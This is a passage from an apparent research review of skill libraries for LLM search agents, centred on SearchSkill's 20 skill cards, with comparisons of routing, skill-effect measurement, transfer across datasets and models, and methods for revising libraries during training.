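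They also picked out tasks that a model had failed alone and solved with the right skill. On these tasks, two of the models did much worse when they decided for themselves whether to load a skill. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite loaded skills on only 34 per cent of the tasks and solved 26.2 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent when the program inserted them. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.2 per cent, compared with 72.4 per cent. Missed triggers therefore did these models far more harm per task than needless skills did. But there were far fewer tasks of this second kind (141 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, against 772 that it could solve alone), so the two errors differed less in the total number of tasks lost than in the percentages.

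### Routing from the model's own states

Chen and colleagues start from the idea that a model working on a task already represents what it needs. Their router, GAVEL, reads this from the model's internal activity without changing its weights. When someone installs a skill, the model processes the skill's text once, and GAVEL stores a compressed record of a middle layer's activity. During a task, GAVEL compares the activity for each word of the task with these records and shortlists skills. This first step needs only two trained sets of weights, totaling 7.9 million parameters.

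The model then reads each shortlisted skill followed by the task, and GAVEL combines three scores:

$$S(s \mid x) = g(s \mid x) + \alpha L(s \mid x) + \gamma V(s \mid x)$$

Here $g$ is the match from the first step for skill $s$ and task $x$. $L$ is the average log probability the model gives to the task's words after reading the skill, so it rises when the skill makes the task more predictable. $V$ measures how much more probable "yes" is than "no" as the model's answer when asked whether the skill provides what the task needs. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ put the scores on a common scale.

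With Qwen3-32B, GAVEL beat the best competing method by 1.3 to 13.4 points on three sets of written tasks, and by 8.6 to 21.9 points when the need for a skill arose partway through a simulated run. The simulated runs are closer to SearchSkill's setting, where the agent chooses a skill again after each set of passages.

When Qwen3-32B chose from a list of descriptions, it opened the right skill on 1.1 per cent of the 177 *Skill-Use* tasks. GAVEL loaded the right one on 90.9 per cent, but an ordinary search program that always loaded its best match reached 89.7 per cent. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from taking the decision to load a skill away from the model. All these tasks needed a skill, so always loading one had no disadvantage. GAVEL can also decline to load anything, and a mixture of tasks that do and don't need skills would better test whether it declines at the right times.

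### Learning from past results

All these methods choose the skill that looks most relevant, which may not be the one that helps most. *CompSkill* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the ranking based on results. It runs the same model on the same task twice, with a different skill each time, and counts the pair of runs only if one succeeds and the other fails.

The reason for this pairing is that a skill shouldn't get credit for easy tasks. Suppose the odds of success with skill $a$ are $e^{u_a - d}$, where $u_a$ is the skill's usefulness and $d$ is the difficulty of the task. If exactly one of the two runs succeeds, the probability that it was the run with $a$ is

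$$\frac{e^{u_a - d}}{e^{u_a - d} + e^{u_b - d}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_a - u_b)}}$$

The difficulty cancels out, so the result depends only on which skill is more useful. But most runs contribute nothing. For one of the models, only 72 of 318 ToolQA practice tasks gave usable comparisons.

CompSkill completed 256 of 332 ToolQA tasks with one model and 260 with another, more than any other method tested. On the full set of 844 ToolQA tasks, it completed 24 more than the best alternative, a gain of about 3 percentage points. On two other sets of tasks, where practice produced at most eight usable comparisons, it did about as well as the best alternatives.

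Shen and colleagues also gave the agent the right guide together with a second, unnecessary one. The agent completed 8 fewer of 96 tasks when the second guide covered the same database as the first than when it covered a different one. A guide to the right database looks applicable even if it is meant for another kind of question, so it is harder to dismiss than a guide to the wrong database. This result makes it less likely that confusion between SearchSkill's similar cards is harmless, especially since cards from earlier steps stay in the agent's context.

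SearchSkill's discovery phase could use the same method. It would run practice questions with each of two competing cards and protect the one that performs better, instead of protecting every card that appears in a successful run.

### Whether a loaded skill helps

Even a correct choice may not improve the answer. Cho and Park measure this by running each task twice, once with a skill library and once without. They keep only the tasks on which the agent retrieved a skill, and calculate

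$$\text{RAE} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of those tasks, $b$ is the number that the agent got right only with the library, and $c$ is the number that it got right only without it. RAE stands for "retrieval-invoked actual-use effect". If an agent retrieves skills on 50 tasks, and the library rescues 6 answers and spoils 10, the RAE is −8 per cent.

Developers often use a simpler measure, the difference in accuracy between tasks where the agent retrieved a skill and tasks where it didn't. This compares different tasks, so if the agent retrieves skills mainly on easy tasks, the skills will seem to help.

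Cho and Park tested 17 models, with a library of nine skills for programming and one of eight for mathematics. Four models never retrieved a skill on the programming tasks, so the programming results cover the other 13. On three samples of 80 tasks from MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, the RAE was negative in 27 of the 39 combinations of model and sample and positive in 8. The RAE and the simpler measure had opposite signs for 5, 6 and 3 of the 13 models on the three samples. On a second programming set they disagreed for 3 models, this time because the simpler measure hid a benefit.

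| Model and tasks | Simple difference | Rescued | Spoiled | Tasks with retrieval | RAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MBPP+ | +46.2 | 1 | 19 | 78 | −23.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | +14.2 | 3 | 42 | 99 | −39.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, HumanEval+ | −7.0 | 13 | 2 | 71 | +15.5 |

Cho and Park attribute the reversals to the way agents select tasks for retrieval, but the DeepSeek figure has a simpler cause. The model retrieved skills on 78 of 80 tasks, so the simple difference of 46.2 points, which matches 36 correct answers out of 78 against none out of 2, depends on the two remaining tasks. Two tasks are too few to support a conclusion. The paired result is much firmer, because random variation between runs should turn about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, and here the counts were 1 and 19.

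Bad skills might explain the harm, so Cho and Park replaced the skill texts for the two models with the strongest reversals. The table gives the RAE in percentage points.

| Text returned | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite |
|---|---|---|
| Normal skills | −15.9 | −17.9 |
| Irrelevant skills | −15.1 | −15.4 |
| Misleading skills | −9.1 | −17.2 |
| Uninformative filler | −10.2 | −5.0 |

Real skills did no better than irrelevant filler. The filler also hurt performance, so part of the harm must come from the interruption of stopping to call a search function and receiving a block of text. Gemini seemed to do somewhat worse with real skills than with filler, but on the tasks the two conditions shared, the difference was statistically clear in only one of three repetitions.

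A model labelled 85 of the spoiled answers and found no sign in 58 of them that the agent had used the skill. In a few others, the agent broke the required output format, for instance by leaving traces of its search in the code. Human annotators often disagreed on the finer labels, but agreed fairly well on whether the agent had used the skill.

*Skill-Use* suggests that skills can also do harm in a different way, when the agent follows them only in part. It compared 779 runs that opened the right skill with runs of the same model on the same task without a library. The skill tended to help when the run scored above about 0.5 for following it, and to hurt below that. An agent may start with the tools or format that a skill prescribes, fail to finish, and end up with a worse result than its own method would have produced. But a run that goes badly for any other reason will also tend to score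 low on both following the skill and completing the task, so the threshold may overstate the harm from following a skill only in part.

### How much of this applies to 20 search cards

Most of these experiments concern programming, office work or calculation, and use models that weren't trained on the skills. SearchSkill's student, by contrast, has practised choosing from its own index thousands of times. *SkillCoach* provides the best evidence that such practice helps. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on successful runs that had also used skills properly, and its success rate with five distractors rose from 14 to 32 per cent. Training on successful runs without that check raised it only to 18 per cent. SearchSkill's filter similarly rejects runs in which the declared skill doesn't fit the action. However, Zhu and colleagues didn't separately test the effect of requiring the model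 to choose the right skill, so their result supports strict filtering in general more than practice in selection.

The breakpoints in large libraries and the remedies designed for thousands of skills have little bearing on a library of 20 cards. The results on similarity between skills are more relevant, because they appear in synthetic lists of 20, in real libraries with 50 distractors and in database questions. Of these, database questions are the closest to search, and in them a skill that was almost right hurt performance. A developer extending SearchSkill's library would probably be safer adding a card for a new kind of question than a fourth card for long chains.

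Cho and Park found harm even though their libraries were smaller than SearchSkill's, so a short index does not guarantee that skills will help. Some of that harm should be weaker in SearchSkill, though. The student has trained in the exact format in which it receives its cards, so loading one interrupts it less. A search agent can also recover from a poor card, because it reads new passages and chooses again before the next query, while Cho and Park's agents wrote a single final program.

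Counting rescued and spoiled answers would make a test that replaces SearchSkill's cards with irrelevant text more informative. The agent uses a card on every question, so $n$ is the whole test set. If accuracy on 725 questions rose by 2 points with the cards, that could mean 15 rescued answers and none spoiled, or 85 rescued and 70 spoiled. In the second case, better routing might recover many of the 70, and the developer could check which cards the agent had loaded when it went wrong.

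## Whether the skills carry over to new tasks and models

The generator wrote SearchSkill's cards after studying five question sets, and the student learned to use them on training questions from the same five. An operator will have different questions, and perhaps different documents, and may later want to replace the model. A library is worth keeping only if it still helps after these changes.

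| What is new | SearchSkill's test | Library | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions, but not their form | Test questions from the five source sets | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The dataset | PopQA and Bamboogle | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The environment | GAIA, using live web search | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The environment | WebWalkerQA | Built again | Trained again |
| The model | Three proprietary models | Unchanged | New, with no training on the cards |

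How well skills carry over depends heavily on what has changed. *SEAR* (2026) tested robot agents that save their own skills as code and notes. Across two series of results, the agents scored 87.8 and 73.2 on practised tasks started from new positions, but 28.7 and 10.2 on new tasks in a new simulator with different commands.

Most of SearchSkill's published accuracy results are for new questions of a familiar form. A program removed the training questions it could identify as overlapping with the test questions, so the agent had to do more than remember answers. But the test questions came from the same annotators, templates and databases as the questions used to build the cards.

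### New datasets

Neither the library nor the training used questions from PopQA or Bamboogle. SearchSkill scored 51.4 on PopQA and 38.4 on Bamboogle, while the control that imitated GPT-5.4 without a library scored 46.6 and 33.6. The lead of 4.8 points on each is slightly larger than the average of 4.1 on the five datasets that were used, so there is no sign that the benefit shrinks on a new dataset.

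The PopQA result is reasonably firm. With 1,000 questions, the difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.4 to 9.2 points. On Bamboogle, the scores amount to 48 correct answers against 42, out of 125, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

PopQA and Bamboogle also allow a fairer comparison with Search-R1, because they were new to both agents. Search-R1 trained only on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so three of SearchSkill's five source sets were also new to it in the test. SearchSkill led by 10.3 points on PopQA and 2.4 on Bamboogle. However, two other agents trained with rewards, R1-Searcher++ and StepSearch, did better than SearchSkill on Bamboogle, scoring 44.0 and 44.8. The version of SearchSkill with Qwen's own cards scored 31.2 there, below the control.

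Neither PopQA nor Bamboogle is a demanding test of the skill cards. A typical PopQA question asks for one fact about one little-known thing, which is exactly what "single-entity-relation-lookup" describes. Bamboogle's short chains resemble HotpotQA's. Accuracy on Bamboogle did not fall when Hu and colleagues emptied the library, so what carried over to it was probably the trained habit of splitting questions, with little help from the cards' text.

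That habit may be fragile. After the short round of reward training, the instruct model's average over the four multi-hop sets fell by 1.15 points. The whole fall came from Bamboogle, where the model gained 6 correct answers and lost 13, while its scores on the three source sets rose slightly overall. The base model gained 5 and lost 12 on Bamboogle, but it also got worse on MuSiQue, a source set. These counts are small, but they are a reason to test an agent on questions from outside its training sets after any retraining.

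### The open web

Hu and colleagues then gave the trained 7-billion-parameter agent live web search and questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. They kept the library and the weights as they were. The published percentages fit 42 questions at Level 1 and 66 at the harder Level 2, which gives these counts:

| Agent | Level 1 correct | Level 2 correct | Average of the two percentages |
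|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4 | 0 | 4.76 |
| Search-R1 | 7 | 3 | 10.61 |
| SearchSkill | 5 | 4 | 8.98 |

The SearchSkill paper emphasises its better result at Level 2, 6.06 per cent against 4.55 for Search-R1, but the difference is one question. Over both levels SearchSkill answered 9 questions and Search-R1 answered 10, so these results don't show which is better. Both beat the untrained model by only a few answers. If SearchSkill's improvement is evidence that skills carry over to the web, Search-R1's is equally good evidence that search habits learned without a skill library also carry over.

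Part of the difficulty is that the agent can only write a query or an answer. Many GAIA questions require opening a page, reading a file or doing a calculation. None of the 20 cards covers these, so better search skills alone were unlikely to raise the score much.

For WebWalkerQA, in which an agent must navigate linked web pages, Qwen2.5-7B started again from the six seed cards and built a new library instead of reusing an earlier one. The student then trained on 200 successful runs. On 340 questions that each draw on several sources, the student answered 30 correctly, compared with 21 for the untrained model and 23 for Reflexion, a method in which the model writes notes on its failures and tries again.

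The lead over the untrained model is 2.6 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.0, so it could be due to chance. Even a statistically clear lead would show only that the method works in a new setting, since none of the finished search cards were carried over. To attribute the lead to the skills, Hu and colleagues would also need a control trained on 200 successful runs without a library, and they report none.

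### A readable library that didn't help

The clearest contrary case is *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (Hao and Li, 2026), which tried to recover skills from recordings of clicks and typing in office software. It used 2,000 synthetic recordings of tasks such as editing documents and moving data between programs. Each recording came with the true skill labels, which the method didn't see while grouping the actions.

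It worked in three steps.

1. A program described every action $a_t$ with 15 numbers, covering the kind of action, its place on the screen, its time, and the amount typed or scrolled. It started a new segment wherever $\lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert > \theta$, that is, wherever two successive actions differed by more than a threshold.
2. It reduced each segment to the mean and variance of its actions and sorted the segments into eight clusters.
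3. Qwen3-8B then trained with GRPO, the reward method used for Search-R1, to predict the sequence of skills that a task needs.

Five of the eight clusters were at least 95 per cent pure, meaning that nearly all the segments in each belonged to one true skill. One cluster consisted of clicking, copying, switching windows and pasting, which is recognisable as data transfer. However, the count of five overstates the library's quality, because those clusters held only 3,316 of the 8,290 segments. Two large clusters held 57 per cent of the segments and were 28 and 46 per cent pure.

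Training on the result achieved almost nothing.

| Share of skills predicted correctly (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Source recordings | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| WebArena (web navigation) | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| BrowseComp+ (complex browsing) | 43.5 | 43.3 |

On the source recordings, a program that always guessed the most common skill, whatever the task, scored 34.9 per cent. The trained model scored lower, even though it had trained on this kind of data.

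Hao and Li give several reasons. The summary of a segment loses the order of its actions, so copying, switching windows and pasting has the same mean and variance as those actions in reverse, although only the original order transfers data. The rule for cutting segments found 80 per cent of the true boundaries, but 58 per cent of its cuts were in the wrong place, and with the same threshold it found only 10 per cent of the boundaries in WebArena. The reward came from a model that gave higher scores to plans resembling those in the source recordings, and it was not based on whether any task succeeded.

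SearchSkill avoids most of these faults. Its cards put the steps in order, and the generator tested them by checking whether a search reached the right answer. The two experiments also measure different things, since Hao and Li gave their model only the names of the mined skills, without procedures, and scored it on predicting labels instead of finishing tasks. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether a well-written procedure transfers.

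This result undermines the assumption that a library people can understand must also be useful to an agent. A reviewer who read the data-transfer cluster would have approved it. Hao and Li recommend comparing any such method with a baseline that always makes the most common choice. The same check on SearchSkill would compare it with an agent that loads "bridge-entity-search" before every query, to show how much choosing among the 20 cards adds.

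### Why text might travel better than a habit, or worse

The main reason to expect a written procedure to transfer well is that it includes the conditions for its use. The kinship card, for example, applies only to family roles, so an agent that reads it on a new dataset can notice when a question isn't about a family. A habit comes without such conditions and can depend on accidents of the training data, such as the template wording of 2WikiMultiHopQA.

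A skill card's conditions for use come from the same training questions as its procedure. A generator given only Wikipedia questions is therefore unlikely to write "do not use this for company records". SearchSkill's agent also has to load a card even if it detects that none applies.

A written procedure might transfer worse than a trained habit because no card covers a case that its author didn't foresee. A model with a trained habit will still do something in that case, and probably something sensible if the new question resembles the old ones.

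Adding a library doesn't remove an agent's search habits. SearchSkill's agent kept splitting questions even when it had no skill cards left. A gap in a library is easier to find and fill, because a person can look for the missing card and write it. This helps only if the agent sets aside cards that don't fit, and models differ in how well they do that.

Both arguments concern procedure, but some failures have other causes, such as missing facts. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol wrote skills for Qwen3.5-9B. One skill raised the model's score by 13.5 points on tasks that required following a set procedure. Another, written in the same way, added 0.6 points (interval −1.6 to 2.7) on SimpleQA, where the model lacks the facts. A search card may help more in such cases because it can direct the agent to look for the missing fact, but it can't help if the retriever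 has no passage containing that fact.

### Skills written for other tasks

The gains from curated skills on SkillsBench are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because many of those skills fit their tasks very closely. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, describe a task about finding the days on which rivers flooded. Its three skills together nearly provide the solution, since they explain how to download the water levels, give the exact web address of the flood thresholds, and include code for counting flood days.

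Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and had agents search them for help with 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times per task. They left the curated skills in the collection in one condition and removed them in another. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |
| Curated skills, supplied directly | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
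| Found by search, curated skills included | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Found by search, curated skills removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |

Some of the decline comes from agents failing to find or open the right skill, as in other large libraries. In the last row, transfer is also a problem because every skill was written for some other purpose, and almost all the benefit is gone.

Liu and colleagues conclude that strong models can ignore irrelevant skills while weaker ones do worse with them. The evidence of harm to weaker models is limited. Each condition had 252 runs, so Kimi's loss is about five runs and Qwen's about two. Claude's gain is about eight, and Claude loaded a skill in only 16 per cent of its runs. Skills written for other tasks seem to have made no clear difference to any of the three models.

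Rewriting the skills for the task helped in some conditions. The agent read the task and the skills it had found, attempted a solution, judged its own work without access to the official checker, and then wrote new skills from the useful parts. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1 to 48.2 per cent when the collection included the curated skills, but the rate went from 38.4 to 37.9 per cent when they were removed. Rewriting evidently helps only when the collection already contains relevant material.

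On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with no curated skills, Claude passed 57.7 per cent of the tasks without skills, 61.4 per cent with skills it had found and 65.5 per cent after rewriting them. Rewriting added between 4 and 6 percentage points for all three models. An agent that rewrites its skills has already tried the task once, so some of this gain may come from the second attempt.

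The size of a skill also affects how well it transfers. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) had 11 models work through three sets of office, data and app tasks, saving skills and retrieving them for later tasks. One kind of agent wrote one skill for each whole task, while the other divided each task into subtasks and wrote a skill for each subtask. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

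| Agent | No skills | Skills as text | Skills as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per task | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| One skill per subtask | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Whole-task skills did harm on average and subtask skills helped a little. Text did better than code in both cases.

Feng and colleagues explain the pattern with two measures, both based on the similarity $c_j$ between a skill and each of the $N$ tasks. Specificity is the probability that the skill is at least as close to its nearest task as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance is spread:

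$$\text{abstractness} = \frac{\exp H(\text{softmax}(c/\tau))}{N}$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.1. If a skill is equally relevant to every task, its abstractness is 1. If it is relevant to only one, its abstractness is close to $1/N$. The usefulness of a skill is then the product of the two measures. With invented numbers, a skill that scores 0.9 for specificity and 0.3 for abstractness has a usefulness of 0.27, and one that scores 0.6 for both has 0.36. When they divided a library at its median usefulness and ran the agent with each half, it succeeded more often with the more useful half.

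SearchSkill's cards are on the favourable side of both comparisons, because they are text and the agent picks one for each search instead of one for the whole question. A company could also calculate these scores for the 20 cards against a sample of its own questions before running the agent, since the calculation needs only the text of the cards and questions.

### New models, weaker and stronger

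Hu and colleagues gave the finished library to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as an optional guide to planning their searches. None of the three had trained on the cards, but each scored higher on average with the library than with search alone.

This is in one respect better evidence for the cards than any result from the trained agent, because these models could benefit only from what was in their context. But the comparison still has no control with irrelevant text, and all three are their makers' small, cheap models.

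Other experiments confirm that skills can transfer between models, but the gains vary widely. In *SkillCommit* (2026), skills written by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B by an average of 26.3 points over four tasks, and skills written by GPT-5.4 raised it by 20.8. In *SKILL.PNG* (2026), a text skill tuned for Qwen3.5-4B raised three other models' scores on SearchQA by 1.9 to 5.9 points but made no significant difference on any other benchmark.

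*WikiSkill* (2026) offers a plausible reason for the variation: general procedures transfer, but workarounds for a particular model's weaknesses can make other models perform worse. Skills can also transfer from a weaker model to a stronger one. Those developed with Qwen-3.5-4B raised Gemini-3.5-Flash's score on a mathematics test from 33.0 to 67.5 per cent.

Moving a skill from a strong model to a weak one is often harder. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested weaker models with unchanged published skills that had helped GPT-5.4. In six of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the weaker model did worse with the skill than without it. On spreadsheet tasks, for example, the skill raised GPT-5.4's score from 59.0 to 67.5 per cent but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 48.0 to 39.5.

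The researchers suspected that the skills left out steps that a strong model takes without being told, such as reopening a file to check an edit. To find these steps, a model converted a strong agent's run and a weak agent's run on the same task into lists of labelled steps and compared them. A second model then edited the skill to require the steps the weak agent had omitted. GPT-4.1-mini passed 25.5 per cent of the spreadsheet tasks with the original skill and 48.5 per cent with the edited one. On questions about Wikipedia tables, which were not used in the editing, its accuracy rose from 44.4 to 69.2 per cent.

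The edited skills also helped GPT-5.4 itself, whose score on the spreadsheet tasks rose from 67.5 per cent to between 76.5 and 81.3 per cent. Even a strong model seems to skip obvious steps sometimes. Spelling them out may be the best way to make skills transfer between stronger and weaker models.

SearchSkill's cards were also passed from GPT-5.4 to a 7-billion-parameter student, and the student improved. This may be because it was trained with the cards on runs that showed every step. It is not known whether an untrained Qwen2.5-7B would gain from GPT-5.4's cards, but Lan and colleagues' results suggest that it might not.

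SearchSkill trained only models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, so its results don't show how much the cards would help a much stronger model. The evidence from other skills conflicts. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, from Gemma-4-E4B to Claude Opus 5, on 607 tasks with and without human-written skills. Every model improved a little with the skills, and the size of the gain didn't clearly depend on the model's strength.

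Yang and colleagues' headline figures come from 103 tasks, chosen mainly because the skill had helped the frontier models at least 10 points more than the weak ones, so a large gap was guaranteed. On these tasks, skills added 29.2 points for the frontier models and 1.2 for the weak ones. The weak models' failures are more informative than the gap. In 86 per cent of their failed runs, the agent broke a requirement that the skill stated, so these models had received the instructions but hadn't carried them out.

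Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillForgeBench* that skills helped stronger models more on one measure. With skills, the share of tasks in which the model met every requirement rose by 19.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the share of individual requirements met rose by similar amounts for all models, between 5.1 and 7.4 points.

Much of this could be because a task counts as complete only if the model meets every requirement. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements. If a skill raises a model's chance of meeting each one from 85 to 91 per cent, the model will complete 39 per cent of tasks instead of 20. If the skill raises a weaker model's chance from 70 to 76 per cent, that model will complete 6 per cent instead of 3. The skill helps both models equally with each requirement, but the stronger one completes many more additional tasks.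 The benchmark's tasks and requirements were also built from the skills, which probably enlarges the gains for all models.

Two other studies add little certainty. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) tested skills on financial work and found that, even after corrections, stronger models didn't consistently score higher when using skills, and it draws no conclusion about which model benefits most. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), weaker models mostly recombined the skills they were given, while stronger ones reused some and wrote new approaches where the skills were inadequate. If search agents behave similarly, gaps in a skill library would limit a stronger model less.

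A frontier model would probably gain little from being told to find the city before the mayor, since it would do that anyway. It might gain more from the checking and stopping rules, which even strong models apply inconsistently, and most from cards containing local facts, such as where a company keeps its current policies. Testing the library on such a model would be cheap because it requires no training. Hu and colleagues spent $17.20 on the final comparisons with all three proprietary models.

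## Whether discovery and training should stay separate

Hu and colleagues finish the library before they train the student. Others keep revising the library while the model trains, or use it during training and remove it by the end.

We can call these designs a fixed library, a jointly trained library and absorbed skills. They differ in whether a person can still read the skills the agent relies on, whether an operator can change those skills without retraining, how much work it takes to pick the right skill, and what happens when the tasks change.

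### Reward training with a fixed library

After supervised fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues gave the SearchSkill agents a short round of GRPO and left the library as it was. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{EM}} + \lambda_e r_{\text{evi}} - \lambda_d r_{\text{dup}}$$

where $r_{\text{EM}}$ rewards a correct answer, $r_{\text{evi}}$ rewards retrieving a passage that contains the answer, $r_{\text{dup}}$ counts against duplicate searches, and the two constants set how much the extra terms matter.

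The 7-billion-parameter instruct model searched less afterwards (2.48 times per question instead of 2.98) but was no more accurate (an average EM of 34.20 instead of 35.35). The 7-billion-parameter base model's average on the same four multi-hop sets fell further, from 35.7 to 32.8, and its number of valid searches collapsed later in training. Hu and colleagues blame the design of the reward. The penalty for duplicates may have contributed, because an agent can avoid it by searching less. The two 3-billion-parameter models each gained less than half a point.

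Hu and colleagues also report that reward training made the instruct model more likely to base a query on earlier results and to give an answer that matched its evidence. But they measured this only on questions the model got wrong before training and right after it. The later run will nearly always look better on questions chosen because it succeeded.

Reward training with a fixed library can change when an agent stops searching. It isn't clear whether the fixed library limited accuracy, because no version of the experiment revised the cards during the same training. A poor reward or too little training could also explain the result.

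### SkillRL's revision loop

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLRL*, argue that a library written in advance can't cover every situation an improving agent will reach. Their agent, SkillRL, starts with skills that OpenAI's o3 wrote from the runs of an untrained Qwen2.5-7B. The o3 model extracts the decisions that mattered in a successful run. For a failed run, it writes a short lesson on where the run went wrong, what the agent should have done and how to avoid similar failures.

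The library has two levels. General skills, such as checking that a goal is complete before stopping, are in the agent's context on every task. Task-specific skills cover one category of task, and a program adds up to six of them by comparing the task's description with each skill. The model first trains on o3's demonstrations of how to use skills, and then learns by GRPO. During GRPO, the library changes as follows:

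1. At regular intervals, a program measures the agent's success rate in each category of task.
2. For categories below 40 per cent, it collects a varied sample of failed runs.
3. o3 reads the failures and the current library, and proposes new skills and changes to old ones.
4. Training continues with the updated library.

SkillRL's library grew from 55 skills to 100 over 150 training steps. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away, SkillRL succeeded 89.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.4 per cent when the library was frozen at its starting point. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it succeeded 72.7 per cent of the time with the growing library and 70.3 per cent with the frozen one.

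This fairly direct comparison of a fixed and a jointly trained library favours revision. But the frozen library was a first draft that hadn't been through four rounds of testing, as SearchSkill's had, so revision had more to correct. SkillRL also averaged 47.1 on the seven search question sets, but Xia and colleagues didn't report results for a frozen version there.

### One reward for selecting, using and writing skills

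SkillRL does not use the training reward to update the model that writes the skills. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains one model for every step. The model writes a query to search the library, ranks the skills it finds, attempts the task with the top one, and writes a new skill from the run. The library starts empty and gains a new skill only if the run succeeded.

All the training signals come from the result of the run, $r$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model's actions receive $r$ itself. To reward good ranking, the program keeps a running average for every skill $s$ that the search returned:

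$$U(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,U(s) + \alpha r$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly old results fade. The model earns more for a ranking that agrees with these averages. For writing a skill, the reward is $r - \hat{U}$, where $\hat{U}$ is the highest average among the skills it found. If the best of these has an average of 0.9, a successful run earns only 0.1 for the new skill, because the library already handles such tasks. If the best average is 0.2, success earns 0.8. The model therefore has most to gain by writing skills where the library is weak.

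Skill1 scored 97.5 per cent on ALFWorld. Its score fell to 91.8 without learned selection, 92.4 when the library stored raw runs instead of written skills, and 80.9 with no library. Shi and colleagues say they haven't tested it in search environments.

Each skill's average includes the result of every run in which the search returned that skill, even if the model didn't use it, so a useless skill can build up a good record by appearing beside a useful one. Skill1's library also grew quickly, from 915 skills after 20 training steps to its limit of 5,000 by step 100, when each step took about 1.7 times as long as a step of plain GRPO. Each entry is readable, but no one is likely to review 5,000 of them while they are still changing.

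Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*. Their agent works through chains of similar tasks and can reuse skills it wrote on earlier ones. On AppWorld, a set of programming tasks across simulated apps, this improved completion by 8.9 per cent and reduced the text the agent generated by 59 per cent.

### Why the value of a card changes

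A card's usefulness to the model can change during training even if its text stays the same. An untrained model may be unable to follow the kinship card. After some training it can, so the card helps. Later the model may look up the husband and then the husband's father without being told, and the card only adds text to read.

A card that once helped can also start to interfere. *SkillForge* (2026), a system that retires skills during training, provides some evidence of this. In a hand-labelled collection of the skills it retired, this kind of rigidity was the most common problem.

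In a WebShop example from *Before the Next Rollout* (2026), one skill told the agent to put every product requirement into its first query, which could lead to repeated, overly narrow searches. The proposed revision has the agent start with a broader query and check the requirements before buying. SearchSkill's "multi-constraint-query-anchoring" skill also has the agent combine several clues in one query, so it could cause the same problem for an agent that has learned to search step by step. In the WebShop experiment, most accepted edits in the first 50 rounds of training added skills, while most later edits modified existing ones.

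A fixed library can't be updated to reflect these changes during training. That matters less if training is short, as it was for SearchSkill, because the model has less time to change so much that its cards no longer suit it.

### Measuring a card by withholding it

To revise a library sensibly, a developer needs to know which cards still help. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to measure this with little extra computation. GRPO already makes the agent attempt each task several times. In each attempt, their system, TrackRL, decides at random whether to give or withhold each selected skill, with a separate draw for each one.

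The attempts share the same task and the same model, so a hard task can't make a good skill look bad. The separate draws also stop a useless skill from taking credit for a useful one, at least on average. For skill $s$ in a group of attempts $g$, the estimated effect and its weight are

$$d_{s,g} = \frac{c^+}{n^+} - \frac{c^-}{n^-}, \qquad w_{s,g} = \frac{n^+ n^-}{n^+ + n^-}$$

where $n^+$ attempts had the skill and $c^+$ of them succeeded, and $n^-$ and $c^-$ are the same counts for attempts without it. The weight is larger when the group has more attempts and splits them more evenly. A skill's utility is the weighted average of these effects, with older comparisons counting for less.

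Suppose a SearchSkill agent attempts the mayor question eight times, five with the relation-chain card and three without it. If four of the five attempts with the card succeed and one of the three without it does, the card's estimated effect is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, with a weight of 15/8, or about 1.9. A single group of eight attempts is weak evidence, but training produces thousands of such groups.

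An effect of zero is ambiguous. All eight attempts might succeed because the agent no longer needs the card, or all eight might fail because the card is no help. TrackRL therefore also estimates the model's mastery, which is roughly its success rate when the skill is withheld:

$$m_s = \frac{c^- + 1}{n^- + 2}$$

With three withheld attempts, mastery is 0.8 if all succeed and 0.2 if all fail. Once there is enough evidence, TrackRL removes a skill that is clearly harmful. It retires a skill that no longer helps if mastery is also high, both in absolute terms and compared with the model's usual success on that type of task. TrackRL retired one skill at step 39, after its mastery rose from 0.5 to 0.97. It kept another to the end, with a utility of 0.07 based on 310 comparisons.

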